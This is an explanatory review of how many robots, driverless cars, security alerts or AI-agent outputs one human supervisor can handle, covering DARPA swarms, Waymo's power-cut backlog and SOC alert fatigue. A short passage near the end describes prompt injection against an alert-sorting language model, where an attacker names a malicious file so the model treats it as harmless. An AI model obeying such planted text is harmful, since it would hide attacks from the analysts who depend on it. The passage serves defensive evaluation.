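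Across shifts, overload seems to have depended less on the number of vehicles than on what was going wrong. The highest share of overload, about 9%, came in a one-hour shift with only 26 simulated vehicles, although another shift with 26 had none. The longest overload came with 30 simulated vehicles, while the communications network was failing and the team was restarting its systems. In the largest deployment, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles available, the commander who wore the sensors was never overloaded, but a second commander was sharing the work.

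The "100" in the title also needs qualifying. On the visitors' day, the team had 91 real vehicles, and the commander launched 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The commander later deployed 103 different vehicles after the team added 30 simulated ones. These counts cover vehicles used over a period, and many were out of action at any given moment. On another day, the commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at once, all of them simulated. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another system in the programme, which aimed to let one operator command more than 150.

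Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, so an ordinary operator would probably struggle more. The headset had no eye-tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from a model of somebody supervising a single aircraft. This seriously weakens the workload estimates, because the commander's job is largely visual.

The commander in the exercise avoided the fan-out limit by directing groups. Twenty drones that share a task may need only one command, so this kind of relatedness greatly increases the number of robots one person can direct. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that group commands were necessary for large teams but made it harder for the operator to observe and direct individual members. Treating twenty robots as a unit therefore makes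 it harder to spot one that is misbehaving.

### Identical and mixed vehicles

The usual formula assumes identical robots, but the same idea applies to mixed teams. One operator can direct the team as long as the shares of attention its robots need add up to no more than 1. Three robots that each need a fifth of the operator's time leave room for one that needs two-fifths. This sum leaves out the effort of switching between robots.

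Cummings and Mitchell expected switching to take time, because an operator who turns to a new aircraft has to rebuild a mental picture of its situation. They could not measure this time because their software recorded when a participant selected an aircraft, but not when the participant had understood its situation. The aircraft were identical, but one might be late for a target while another was flying towards a threat, so using the same model throughout doesn't remove the delay. The similarity of the robots' situations probably matters more.

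The DARPA swarm had ground robots and several models of drone, but its commanders rarely had to think about the differences. A commander could ask for a building to be surveyed, and the software chose drones by the position of their cameras, regardless of model. Commanders had much more trouble telling real drones from simulated ones, because the display used the same symbol for both and they had to point at a vehicle to find out which it was.

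In some shifts, the automatic system assigned real and simulated drones to the same task. One commander had to search the launch area and start only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety spotters. A commander described selecting single vehicles as "not only tedious, but error prone", and said that it left no attention for higher-level tasks. Nobody reported how many selections were wrong. Still, this is a clear case of similarity making supervision harder, because the vehicles looked alike but differed in the one respect that mattered for safety.

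When several people supervise a team of robots, they can divide it by type of task and switch between tasks less often. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, found a correlation between task specialisation and performance in such groups, though this doesn't establish that specialising affected performance. A direct test would have the same operators supervise a team of identical robots and a mixed team of the same size, and count their mistakes with each. Neither the aircraft experiment nor the swarm exercise did this.

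### Faults that fan-out doesn't count

A high fan-out is not evidence that the operator would notice a fault. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active whenever it was moving, and the escape-room game counts any activity. A robot searching the wrong building would therefore raise the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a robot can be approaching its target very fast while heading into a dead end.

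Fan-out doesn't measure how closely the operator supervises each robot, and raising it can make faults easier to miss. Suppose the operator in the first example sees only the robot that they are helping, and a fault is visible for 10 seconds at a random moment. The operator will see part of the fault if it overlaps with the 15 seconds that the robot gets in every 75, which has a probability of (15 + 10)/75, or 33%. Now suppose better software lets each robot work alone for 135 seconds. Fan-out doubles to 10, but each robot gets 15 seconds in every 150, so the probability halves to 17%. A display of the whole team or an automatic alarm would improve both figures, and a fault that leaves lasting traces would be easier to catch.

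Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, measured detection itself. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone disappeared partway through each clip, and participants had to say what colour it was. Each clip was too short for the vigilance decrement to matter within it. The task has no false-alarm rate because a drone disappeared every time. With four colours to choose from, a guess would be right about a quarter of the time.

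Hunt and colleagues were mainly interested in changes in load. When the number of drones rose or fell by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When it rose by eight, people were less accurate than when the same number of drones followed no change, and when it fell by eight, they were more accurate. Accuracy can therefore depend on the load just before a task as well as the load during it. An operator who has just taken over a colleague's robots may struggle with a team size that someone who has worked with it all morning handles well.

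Participants' ratings of their own workload followed a different pattern from their accuracy. Hunt and colleagues compared these ratings with those for the same number of drones when that number had not changed since the previous clip. Workload tended to be equal or higher after a small decrease and equal or lower after a small increase, while accuracy changed little in either case. After large changes, the differences in workload faded but those in accuracy remained. Workload is therefore a doubtful substitute for accuracy, and the DARPA exercise, which had far larger teams, measured workload without counting what the commanders missed.

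## Remote helpers for driverless cars

Operators of robot teams usually have to notice for themselves that a robot needs help, and in Cummings and Mitchell's aircraft experiment most of the delay came from problems that nobody had noticed. Companies that run driverless cars avoid this delay by having the car send a request for help. One helper can then serve dozens of cars, as long as the requests don't all arrive together.

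### How a car asks for help

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies about the people who help their vehicles remotely. Most replied that these helpers give advice and never drive. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the helpers for Aurora's driverless trucks to dispatchers who advise human drivers. Tesla is the main exception, because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort.

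Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, describes the process in more detail in its reply to Markey. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and a central system assigns the request to a free helper with the right certification. The helper sends back information or a suggested path, which the software checks against current conditions and can reject. The helper then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next request, probably from a different car. Answers take "a matter of seconds" on average, and the software usually resolves the ambiguity itself before the answer arrives.

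Waymo's helpers don't continuously watch any car, so the number of requests measures their load better than the number of cars does. If the software doesn't recognise that a situation is unusual, it sends no request, so no helper can catch the problem. Helpers can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a helper gave it incorrect information. The software could have rejected the information but didn't.

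### Seventy helpers and 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any moment and a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per helper. This is an estimate, because some of the cars would have been parked or charging, and Waymo's count of 70 includes a specialist team that handles collisions and deals with the police. The company withheld its actual ratio as confidential.

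Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week. Waymo's cars were then completing about 400,000 paid rides a week, or one ride for every 106 seconds of staff time, including helpers' idle time. The average ride can't have needed more help than that, but it may have needed much less. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their vehicles get help.

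The ratio may well have changed since. Waymo operated in six US cities in February and 15 by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week in California alone in September. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than before, so the number of helpers may not have to grow as fast as the fleet.

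### Requests with a common cause

Waymo has not published its own figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. That is 90,000 seconds of work an hour, which keeps 90,000/3,600 = 25 helpers busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy helpers varies around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5, so a team of 70 would practically never all be busy at once. If each car requests help every ten minutes instead, an average of 150 helpers would be busy.

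Those 150 helpers reflect a higher load, whatever its cause. Related requests can overwhelm the team even when the average load stays the same. Suppose each car still asks once an hour on average, but the requests arrive in groups of 100 that share a cause. The average is still 25 busy helpers, but a new group arrives every two minutes or so, and for the next 30 seconds 100 cars need help from a team of 70. The chance of this happening at any given moment is about 22%.

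| Requests from 3,000 cars, 30 seconds each | Helpers needed on average | Result with 70 helpers |
|---|---|---|
| Once an hour, independent | 25 | Cars almost never wait |
| Once an hour, in groups of 100 | 25 | Too few helpers about 22% of the time |
| Every ten minutes | 150 | Average wait of about 11 minutes |
| All at once | 3,000, briefly | Last car gets its answer after 21 minutes |

The wait in the third row levels off at 11 minutes because a car that is already waiting sends no new requests. If cars stop while they wait, more than half the fleet is stopped by that point.

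Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, study how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. Most of their batches come from a single car, which sends many simulated versions of the road ahead to different helpers, but they note that a dense group of cars could also produce them. When requests are independent, a larger centre runs more smoothly because random peaks and lulls increasingly cancel out. Daw and colleagues prove that this smoothing fails when batches grow in proportion to the staff. The number of unfinished requests then jumps with each batch and falls slowly afterwards. Hiring helpers in proportion to the fleet therefore won't remove the peaks if one cause can affect the whole fleet. Daw and colleagues still found remote helpers much more efficient than a safety driver in every car.

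*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate by Goodall that 19,072 helpers working in shifts could support all American driving if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. If an emergency made 147,000 vehicles request help at once, they would outnumber the helpers by almost eight to one. The 397-hour figure comes from Waymo's Californian records for 2018, so the estimate is rather dated. But if cars needed help less often in ordinary driving, a smaller staff would be justified, and the shortage in an emergency would be worse.

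A simulation by Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, separates the effect of relatedness from that of load more cleanly. One operator had to take full control of each vehicle on the difficult 30% of its route, and could control only one vehicle at a time. Nickerson and Skiena calculated that a group of vehicles taking different routes could finish 2.8 times as fast as if they made the trip one after another, but a group taking the same route could finish only 2.3 times as fast. The share of difficult road was equal in both cases, but different routes made it easier to plan the trips so that no two vehicles needed the operator at once.

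Nickerson and Skiena compare remote operators to a call centre, where a local emergency can overwhelm the local office and calls have to go elsewhere. Waymo's helpers in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines can share work in this way, but a large enough local surge will still occupy all of them. If 500 cars in one city each requested help with a dark traffic light every three minutes, those cars alone would need 83 helpers.

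### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a helper a request to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer.

Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing to California's utilities regulator. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., confirmation requests rose far above their usual volume and helpers took longer to respond. Some cars stood waiting at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m. and worked faster to park the cars or return them to depots. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes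 or longer. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself.

The filing doesn't give the number of cars that requested help at once or how long they waited. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, mentions only "a concentrated spike" in requests and a backlog. It also reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The 1,593 stops don't show the size of the backlog because they include stops for heavy traffic and other drivers' behaviour. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

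SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires. Waymo's hotline for emergency crews was also overloaded. The Voice of San Francisco reports that city staff called it 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold.

These are failures of speed, and it is unclear whether the helpers' answers also got worse as requests piled up, because Waymo has not published their error rates. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That distinction is not entirely clear, because the software's caution generated the requests. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks early in its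 deployment and was adjusting them to its larger scale.

The power cut may have weakened the response as well as increasing demand. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which could cut cars off from their helpers, although Waymo's explanation concerns the volume of requests. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others. Answering a car's request doesn't free it if another car is in the way, so helpers may have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each request separately.

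When a remote helper doesn't answer, companies generally rely on stopping as the safe response. Aurora, for instance, says its trucks would pull safely off the freeway. This works well for one vehicle with somewhere to pull over, but dozens of cars stopped at junctions can block the surrounding streets. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) found that in many incidents with failing driverless cars, emergency crews had to contact the remote helpers or disable the self-driving system themselves. It suggests that better remote assistance could reduce this bottleneck.

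### One answer for the whole fleet

The cars at dark traffic lights were all sending much the same request. Somebody who knew that the power was out across the district could have given one answer for all of them. The surge in requests was a strong clue that they were related, since hundreds of cars are unlikely to meet unrelated broken lights in the same hour. But a shared pool divides the requests among many helpers, who may each see only a few dark lights, so someone has to look at the requests together to recognise the common cause.

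After the power cut, Waymo added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a Waymo director, as saying that in such cases the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". If marking the region eliminated nine requests in ten, the example would need 15 helpers instead of 150. Waymo's filing gives no figure for the actual reduction.

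A shared answer also spreads mistakes. The helper who gave wrong information about the school bus misled one car, but a wrong instruction to the fleet could mislead every car in the region. Those cars would also stop sending the requests that might have revealed the mistake. During the power cut, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating a dark light as a four-way stop could be wrong.

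Motional, which also replied to Markey, uses its helpers' decisions to improve the whole fleet more gradually. Paths that a helper has reviewed can become training data for the driving software. The share of Motional's remote sessions that involved unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% in 2022 to about 6% in early 2026, which the company attributes to better lane changing and avoidance. These figures are shares of all sessions, so they don't show how much the total number fell.

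Recognising a common cause helps only once somebody has worked out how to respond to it. Zoox, a robotaxi company, has a more general defence. It tracks how busy its helpers are and, when necessary, makes fewer robotaxis available, brings in more helpers or moves sessions to another centre. This could work even when nobody has identified the cause, provided that the company acts quickly. In San Francisco, Waymo did not suspend its service until almost an hour after the surge began.

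### Rules on staffing

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance, and *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* found no jurisdiction that required one operator per car. China seems to have come closest. According to a commentary on Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles but have since relaxed the rule.

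With one helper for every three cars, a fleet of 3,000 cars would have 1,000 helpers. They could answer 3,000 simultaneous 30-second requests in a minute and a half, whereas 70 helpers would need 21 minutes. But in a normal hour, 25 helpers would be busy and the other 975 would be idle. A limit on response time would let companies choose between hiring more helpers and reducing the number of requests.

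Such a limit already seems to apply to Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. At the hearing, city supervisor Bilal Mahmood contrasted the roughly 50 minutes one caller spent on hold with the 30 seconds "that the law requires." Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Missy Cummings, co-author of the aircraft experiment, wants regulation of how robotaxi companies use remote assistance. Waymo has opposed a response-time standard for passenger support, a separate service, arguing that staffing needs change as fleets grow and the cars improve.

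Any limit for remote assistance would have to apply during surges, because surges may not show up in an average. Waymo gave Markey its average of "a matter of seconds" less than two months after the power cut.

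## Analysts in security operations centres

Waymo could reduce its helpers' workload by having its cars send fewer requests. Security teams similarly switch off some alerts about their computer networks, but one of those alerts might have been the only sign of an attack.

These teams work in *security operations centres*. Nobody can read a record of every login, download and connection in a large organisation, so software checks the records against *detection rules*, which describe suspicious activity, such as a long run of wrong passwords. A match raises an alert. As Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) explain in *SAIBERSOC*, first-tier analysts sort the alerts and escalate possible threats to more experienced colleagues, who investigate them and decide how to contain them. The first-tier analysts close the other alerts.

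An analyst's load is the number of alerts they have to sort. Many alerts are related, because one attacker can set off several rules, and one harmless program on a thousand computers can set off the same rule a thousand times.

### Alerts per analyst

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) analysed four years of network alerts from the security operations centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility in Illinois. Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre received about 25,000 of these alerts a day. Automatic blocking dealt with 45% of them, which left nearly 13,800 a day for a team of nine, or about 1,500 each. The team also received alerts from other tools.

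*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) uses a rate of 12 alerts per analyst per hour. At that rate, if all nine members of the Illinois team did nothing but examine alerts for eight hours every day, they could examine 864 a day, or about 6% of the total. This is only a rough estimate, but the commonly cited figures come from companies that sell security products, and they vary widely. *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2019 Cisco survey in which organisations investigated 51% of their alerts, and a 2018 Demisto report that implies 7%.

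Only about 0.01% of the Illinois alerts were related to a successful attack, and nearly all of those seem to come from a single attack. In November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password and used it to scan and attack other machines. This set off 1,101 alerts in under four hours. Alerts related to successful attacks totalled 1,114 over the 20 months.

An analyst reading these alerts one at a time would have had to pick each one out from thousands of others. They are hard to miss when grouped by machine, because the server produced 1,100 alerts, while machines average 0.14 over four hours. Even so, nearly three and a half hours passed after the first alert, at 3:44 a.m., before an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off. The time of night may have contributed to the delay. In 20 years of incident reports, attacks began at all hours, but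 analysts discovered most of them during the working day, when more staff were on duty.

Even if analysts had examined every network alert and made no mistakes, they could have caught only seven of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 from those alerts, because the other four could not have been detected that way.

### Alert fatigue

Analysts who face this many alerts, nearly all of them unimportant, may get worse at responding to them, which is known as *alert fatigue*. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines it by three quantities: the share of alerts that nobody decides on, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the fall in accuracy over a shift.

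The first of these can rise simply because analysts run out of time. A fall in accuracy over a shift would be a real decline in judgement, similar to the vigilance decrement, but the evidence Ndichu and colleagues cite for it comes from analysts' own accounts. They also describe how analysts cope, for example by skimming for alerts that the software rates as severe or by suppressing whole categories. Both habits act like a stricter threshold. Yang and colleagues note that in the data breach at the American retailer Target, security tools had raised alerts that the centre did not act on.

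### More false alarms among the same number of alerts

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports a test with 51 people recruited through a university's computing courses, mailing lists and security office. Each sorted 50 simulated alerts, with no time limit and no feedback. False alarms made up 50% of the alerts for one group and 86% for the other. The paper uses "false alarm rate" to mean this share of alerts, not the share of all harmless activity that triggers an alert.

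Every alert concerned "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020) gives the example of a true alarm in which the logins came from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers. Another alarm, for logins from London and Miami less than an hour apart, was false because the Miami login came from a mobile phone, and a phone abroad may connect through its home country. Participants could consult a guide that explained such cases.

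| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Hit rate, median | 83% | 86% |
| Hit rate, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Precision, median | 80% | 33% |
| Time for the whole task, median | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The differences in precision and time were statistically significant, but the difference in hit rate was not. Precision fell even though the two groups hardly differed in how they treated a given false alarm. The mean hit rates and the mean shares of correct answers (75% and 76%) imply that the first group escalated about 28% of the false alarms it saw and the second about 23%. The second group made more wrong escalations because it saw 43 false alarms instead of 25. If it had behaved exactly like the first group, its precision would have been about 31%, very close to the actual median.

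The extra time may have a similar explanation. Participants took an average of 15.6 seconds per alert in the first group and 21.4 in the second. Both groups would have these averages if everyone spent about 7.5 seconds on a true alarm and 24 on a false one. The paper suggests instead that people who saw few true alarms never got a clear idea of what one looks like.

False alarms may still lower the hit rate. The second group had only seven true alarms to find, so a single miss lowered a participant's hit rate by 14 percentage points, and the mean and the median indicate opposite effects. The paper also cites a 2018 experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as the emails became rarer. That effect appeared when 99% of the emails were harmless, which is closer to conditions in a real centre.

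Everyone sorted 50 alerts, so the experiment tested the mix of alerts and not the load. But a worse mix also reduces how many alerts an analyst can sort in a working day. At 21.4 seconds per alert, an analyst gets through 27% fewer alerts an hour than at 15.6 seconds. Even at the slower speed, the nine people in Illinois could look at 88% of their daily alerts, compared with 6% at Erbacher's rate. Estimates of how many alerts go unexamined therefore depend heavily on what counts as examining one.

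### Fewer irrelevant alerts

Rosso and colleagues had 124 master's students work as analysts under time pressure. In pairs, the students spent 50 minutes on recorded traffic from a real university network, to which the researchers had added two attacks. One set-up used the default detection rules. The other omitted 14% of them, which covered activity such as using chat software or the anonymous browsing network Tor. An open university doesn't forbid these, so alerts about them were irrelevant, and neither attack triggered any of the omitted rules.

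With the default rules, 57% of pairs reported at least one attack, compared with 71% of pairs who had fewer irrelevant alerts. The numbers of reports imply that one pair in the first group and seven in the second found both attacks. Overall, pairs found about 30% of the attacks in the first group and about 46% in the second.

Nearly all the improvement came from one of the two attacks, which exploited a flaw in a mail server and set off exactly one high-priority alert. The odds of reporting it were three times as high in the quieter set-up. The other attack, based on the Mirai malware, set off several high-priority alerts, and the pairs found it about equally often in both set-ups. Related alerts probably explain the difference, since an analyst who overlooks one sign of Mirai has several more chances to notice it.

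Removing the irrelevant alerts both reduced the load and improved the mix, so the result can't be attributed to either change alone. Time still seems to be an important part of the explanation. Participants in the impossible-travel experiment had no deadline, and the clearest effect of a worse mix was that they took longer. The pairs in the university experiment couldn't take extra time, and they missed attacks.

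Pairs who used the quieter set-up also filed slightly more reports about things other than the two attacks, 60 compared with 54, so it did not simply make people more discerning. They may have had more time to follow up suspicions or been more willing to report them. Students earned credit towards their exam for identifying an attacker and faced no penalty for false reports. They had also been told to expect at least one attack, which working analysts have no reason to assume on a typical afternoon.

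### One verdict for many alerts

Analysts can also reduce the load by using what they learn from one alert to judge others. In Illinois, about half of all alerts were *benign triggers*, in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate reason. An analyst needs to know the organisation to recognise these. In a 2015 experiment by Ben-Asher and Gonzalez, knowledge of the particular network improved decisions more than general expertise in security did. This context is transferable, because an analyst who has found out why one server behaves oddly can judge its next alert much faster.

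DeepCASE, van Ede and colleagues' system, applies such a verdict automatically. It considers each alert alongside up to ten earlier alerts from the same device within a day. A neural network learns which earlier alerts help predict the latest one, and the system then groups alerts with similar relevant histories. An analyst checks ten examples from each group, and the verdict applies to the whole group and any future alert that matches it.

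Van Ede and colleagues tested DeepCASE, a system that sorts alerts into groups, on 10.5 million alerts from 20 organisations. In the first month, it grouped 94% of two million alerts into about 1,600 groups. Analysts would have to check ten alerts from each group, or 16,400 in total, plus about 111,000 alerts that the system left ungrouped, nearly all because its neural network was not confident enough about how they related to earlier alerts. That is 94% less work than checking every alert. Over the next four months, the system rated 87% of alerts without any help and reduced the workload by 91%.

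DeepCASE very rarely rated an alert too low. Of the 12,878 alerts from attacks that it rated automatically, it gave all but eight the top rating, and those eight got the second-highest. A simpler method, which merges repeats of the same alert over a day, saved nearly as much work but rated 1.3% of alerts too low. DeepCASE more often rated alerts too high. Only about 2% of the roughly 150,000 alerts it gave the second-highest rating deserved that or higher. The claimed saving counts automatically rated alerts as no work, so an organisation that investigated all the alerts with the second-highest rating would save less.

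The main danger of grouping alerts is that one wrong verdict applies to the whole group. In the first month, 238 of the groups contained alerts with different levels of risk, although most of these mixed only neighbouring levels. Those groups held a third of all grouped alerts, and the largest contained about 280,000. If a group of 1,000 alerts contains ten from an attack, an analyst who checks ten at random has about a 90% chance of seeing none of the attack and clearing the whole group. Van Ede and colleagues calculate that checking ten examples gives an 85% chance of handling a mixed group properly, and that a 99% chance would require checking 262.

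The test also used existing labels in place of an analyst's verdicts, so its error figures leave out new human mistakes. Checking ten examples offers limited protection against these, because the alerts may look so similar that an analyst who misunderstands one misjudges them all. The error would then extend to the whole group.

Grouping alerts can also remove evidence. The Illinois centre's software combined many scanning alerts into summaries that left out the machines under attack. Only 52% of the alerts identified a victim, and Yang and colleagues had to find the other victims in connection records, which the centre keeps for just two years.

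### DeepCASE at a second centre

Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, tested DeepCASE on 24.5 million alerts from five weeks at an educational institution. No real attack had occurred in that time, so they used a version of the data with ten replayed attacks, which produced 616 alerts. DeepCASE classified nearly all the harmless alerts correctly, but it passed nearly all the attack alerts back to analysts as unclassifiable and misclassified most of the rest.

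Passing an alert back is a fairly safe failure because somebody may still examine it, but it leaves the hard part of the job to the analyst. The test also favoured DeepCASE, because the researchers copied some attack alerts from the test data into the training data to give it something to learn from.

Results improved greatly when Teuwen and colleagues first removed alerts from noisy rules, as centres routinely do. With the strictest filtering, DeepCASE's score rose from 0.50 to 0.85 out of 1, on a measure that gives attacks and harmless alerts equal weight. The balance between harmless alerts and attacks mattered far more than the amount of data. One reason may be that DeepCASE looks only at a limited number of earlier alerts, so alerts from a noisy rule can displace the relevant ones. This balance therefore affects automated sorters as well as people.

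Filtering the rules removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts before DeepCASE ran. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), by several of the same researchers, found that rules caused much less unnecessary work if they limited repeated alerts or distinguished successful attacks from failed ones. A working centre applied such design principles and reduced its workload while keeping its coverage. However, rules that match general features of an attack, which are meant to catch more variants, also produced more work.

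### Exclusions that nobody removes

When a rule raises too many false alarms, analysts often add an *exclusion*, which stops it from raising alerts in a particular case. For example, one rule raises an alert when somebody deletes or disables important scheduled tasks in Windows. Upgrades of Microsoft's Defender security software kept setting it off, so in December 2022 a maintainer excluded all activity by machine accounts, which belong to computers rather than people. The change stopped the false alarms, but the rule now also misses attackers who act through a machine account.

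An exclusion in a detection rule extends one verdict further than a DeepCASE group does, because it applies to every future match and leaves no alert for anyone to check. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) measured how exclusions build up in SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many organisations use. They compared successive versions of each rule over nine years and counted a change as a new exclusion if the rule ignored more cases without covering any new activity.

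Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up narrower and 37 wider. The average rule had fewer than 0.1 net added exclusions in the early years and about 0.57 by 2026. An estimated 90% of exclusions were still in force after one year and 87% after three. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran plausibly suggest that exclusions persist because analysts usually review a rule in response to an alert, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would prompt a review.

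Maintainers don't seem to review the riskiest exclusions any sooner. Some rules are the only ones in the collection that cover a particular attack technique, and exclusions on these lasted about as long as exclusions on rules with a backup. But only 71 exclusions were on rules without a backup, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Dhananjeyan and Kumaran analysed the text of the rules and never ran them on a network, so they can show that the rules exclude more activity, but not that any attacks were missed as a result. Many exclusions should probably stay, since Defender still needs upgrades. But the researchers found that an attacker without special privileges could satisfy 64% of the file paths named in exclusions, often just by giving a program the right name. They recommend starting any review with the 12% that are both broad and easy to satisfy.

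Because SigmaHQ is shared, one exclusion can create the same blind spot in many organisations. A maintainer may add it to stop false alarms in one network, but every centre that downloads the update then ignores the same activity, including centres that have never used the software that caused the alarms.

### Language models that sort alerts

A language model could read every alert, including the thousands that a small team would never open. That would greatly reduce the need for strict thresholds and exclusions if the model could tell attacks from benign triggers. There is still very little good evidence on whether it can do this in a working centre.

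Ndichu and colleagues examined in detail 87 studies of AI alert screening published between 2015 and early 2026, 20 of them on language models and other generative AI. They graded each study by the conditions it was tested under, and only a few had evidence from working centres. For language models, they cite Microsoft's randomised trial of its own assistant, Security Copilot, and a 2025 preprint by Singh and colleagues. They grade both below peer-reviewed studies that involve analysts. That higher grade also needs some caution, because it includes DeepCASE, whose results came from replaying old labels.

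The survey probably underrates the newest systems, because it generally required preprints to have at least ten citations and studies of the latest models have had little time to be cited. It made an exception for three preprints from 2025, including the one by Singh and colleagues.

For systems that filter alerts, Ndichu and colleagues recommend holding the share of missed attacks constant and measuring how much shorter the queue becomes. They also recommend training the system on older alerts, testing it on newer ones and reporting how its performance declines over time. For language models, they add measures of how often the model makes things up, how much time it saves analysts and how well it resists *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

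An attacker could use prompt injection to hide a malicious file, for example by giving it a name that makes a model treat it as harmless. If the same model sorts every alert, that name could work on thousands of machines, and a test that counted each alert as an independent trial would badly underestimate the risk. A useful experiment would mix the same attacks with 1,000 and then 10,000 other alerts, repeat some of the attacks across many machines, and count how many the model missed completely.

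## People reviewing the work of AI agents

A security analyst can often sort an alert in seconds, but someone reviewing an AI agent's work has to judge a finished product, such as a program or the answer to a research question, that may look right and still be wrong. People's accuracy when they give one agent their full attention is a rough upper limit on their accuracy with several, unless experience with one agent helps them judge the next.

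### One person and one agent

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python skills each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a *silent defect*, which passed the checks. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They had been told that the checks covered only basic functionality.

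They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Joins classes that are back to back | 1 of 12 (8%) | 4.1 |
| List who attended each class | Drops people who attend several classes | 3 of 12 (25%) | 4.1 |
| Report each machine's current status | Uses the first reading listed, not the latest | 4 of 12 (33%) | 4.0 |
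| Put a waiting list in order | Uses a person's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 (45%) | 4.3 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 (50%) | 3.8 |
| Add up charges and refunds | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 (75%) | 4.5 |

People were almost equally confident on every task, although they fixed nine times as many defects on the easiest task as on the hardest. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5. A manager couldn't have used these ratings to decide which work to check again.

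In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but they tested something specific to the task's requirements in only 40. For example, testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal that the billing program ignored refunds, but rerunning the supplied example might not. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, recognised it in 30 and misread it in the other five, so the main difficulty was working out what to test.

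More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it.

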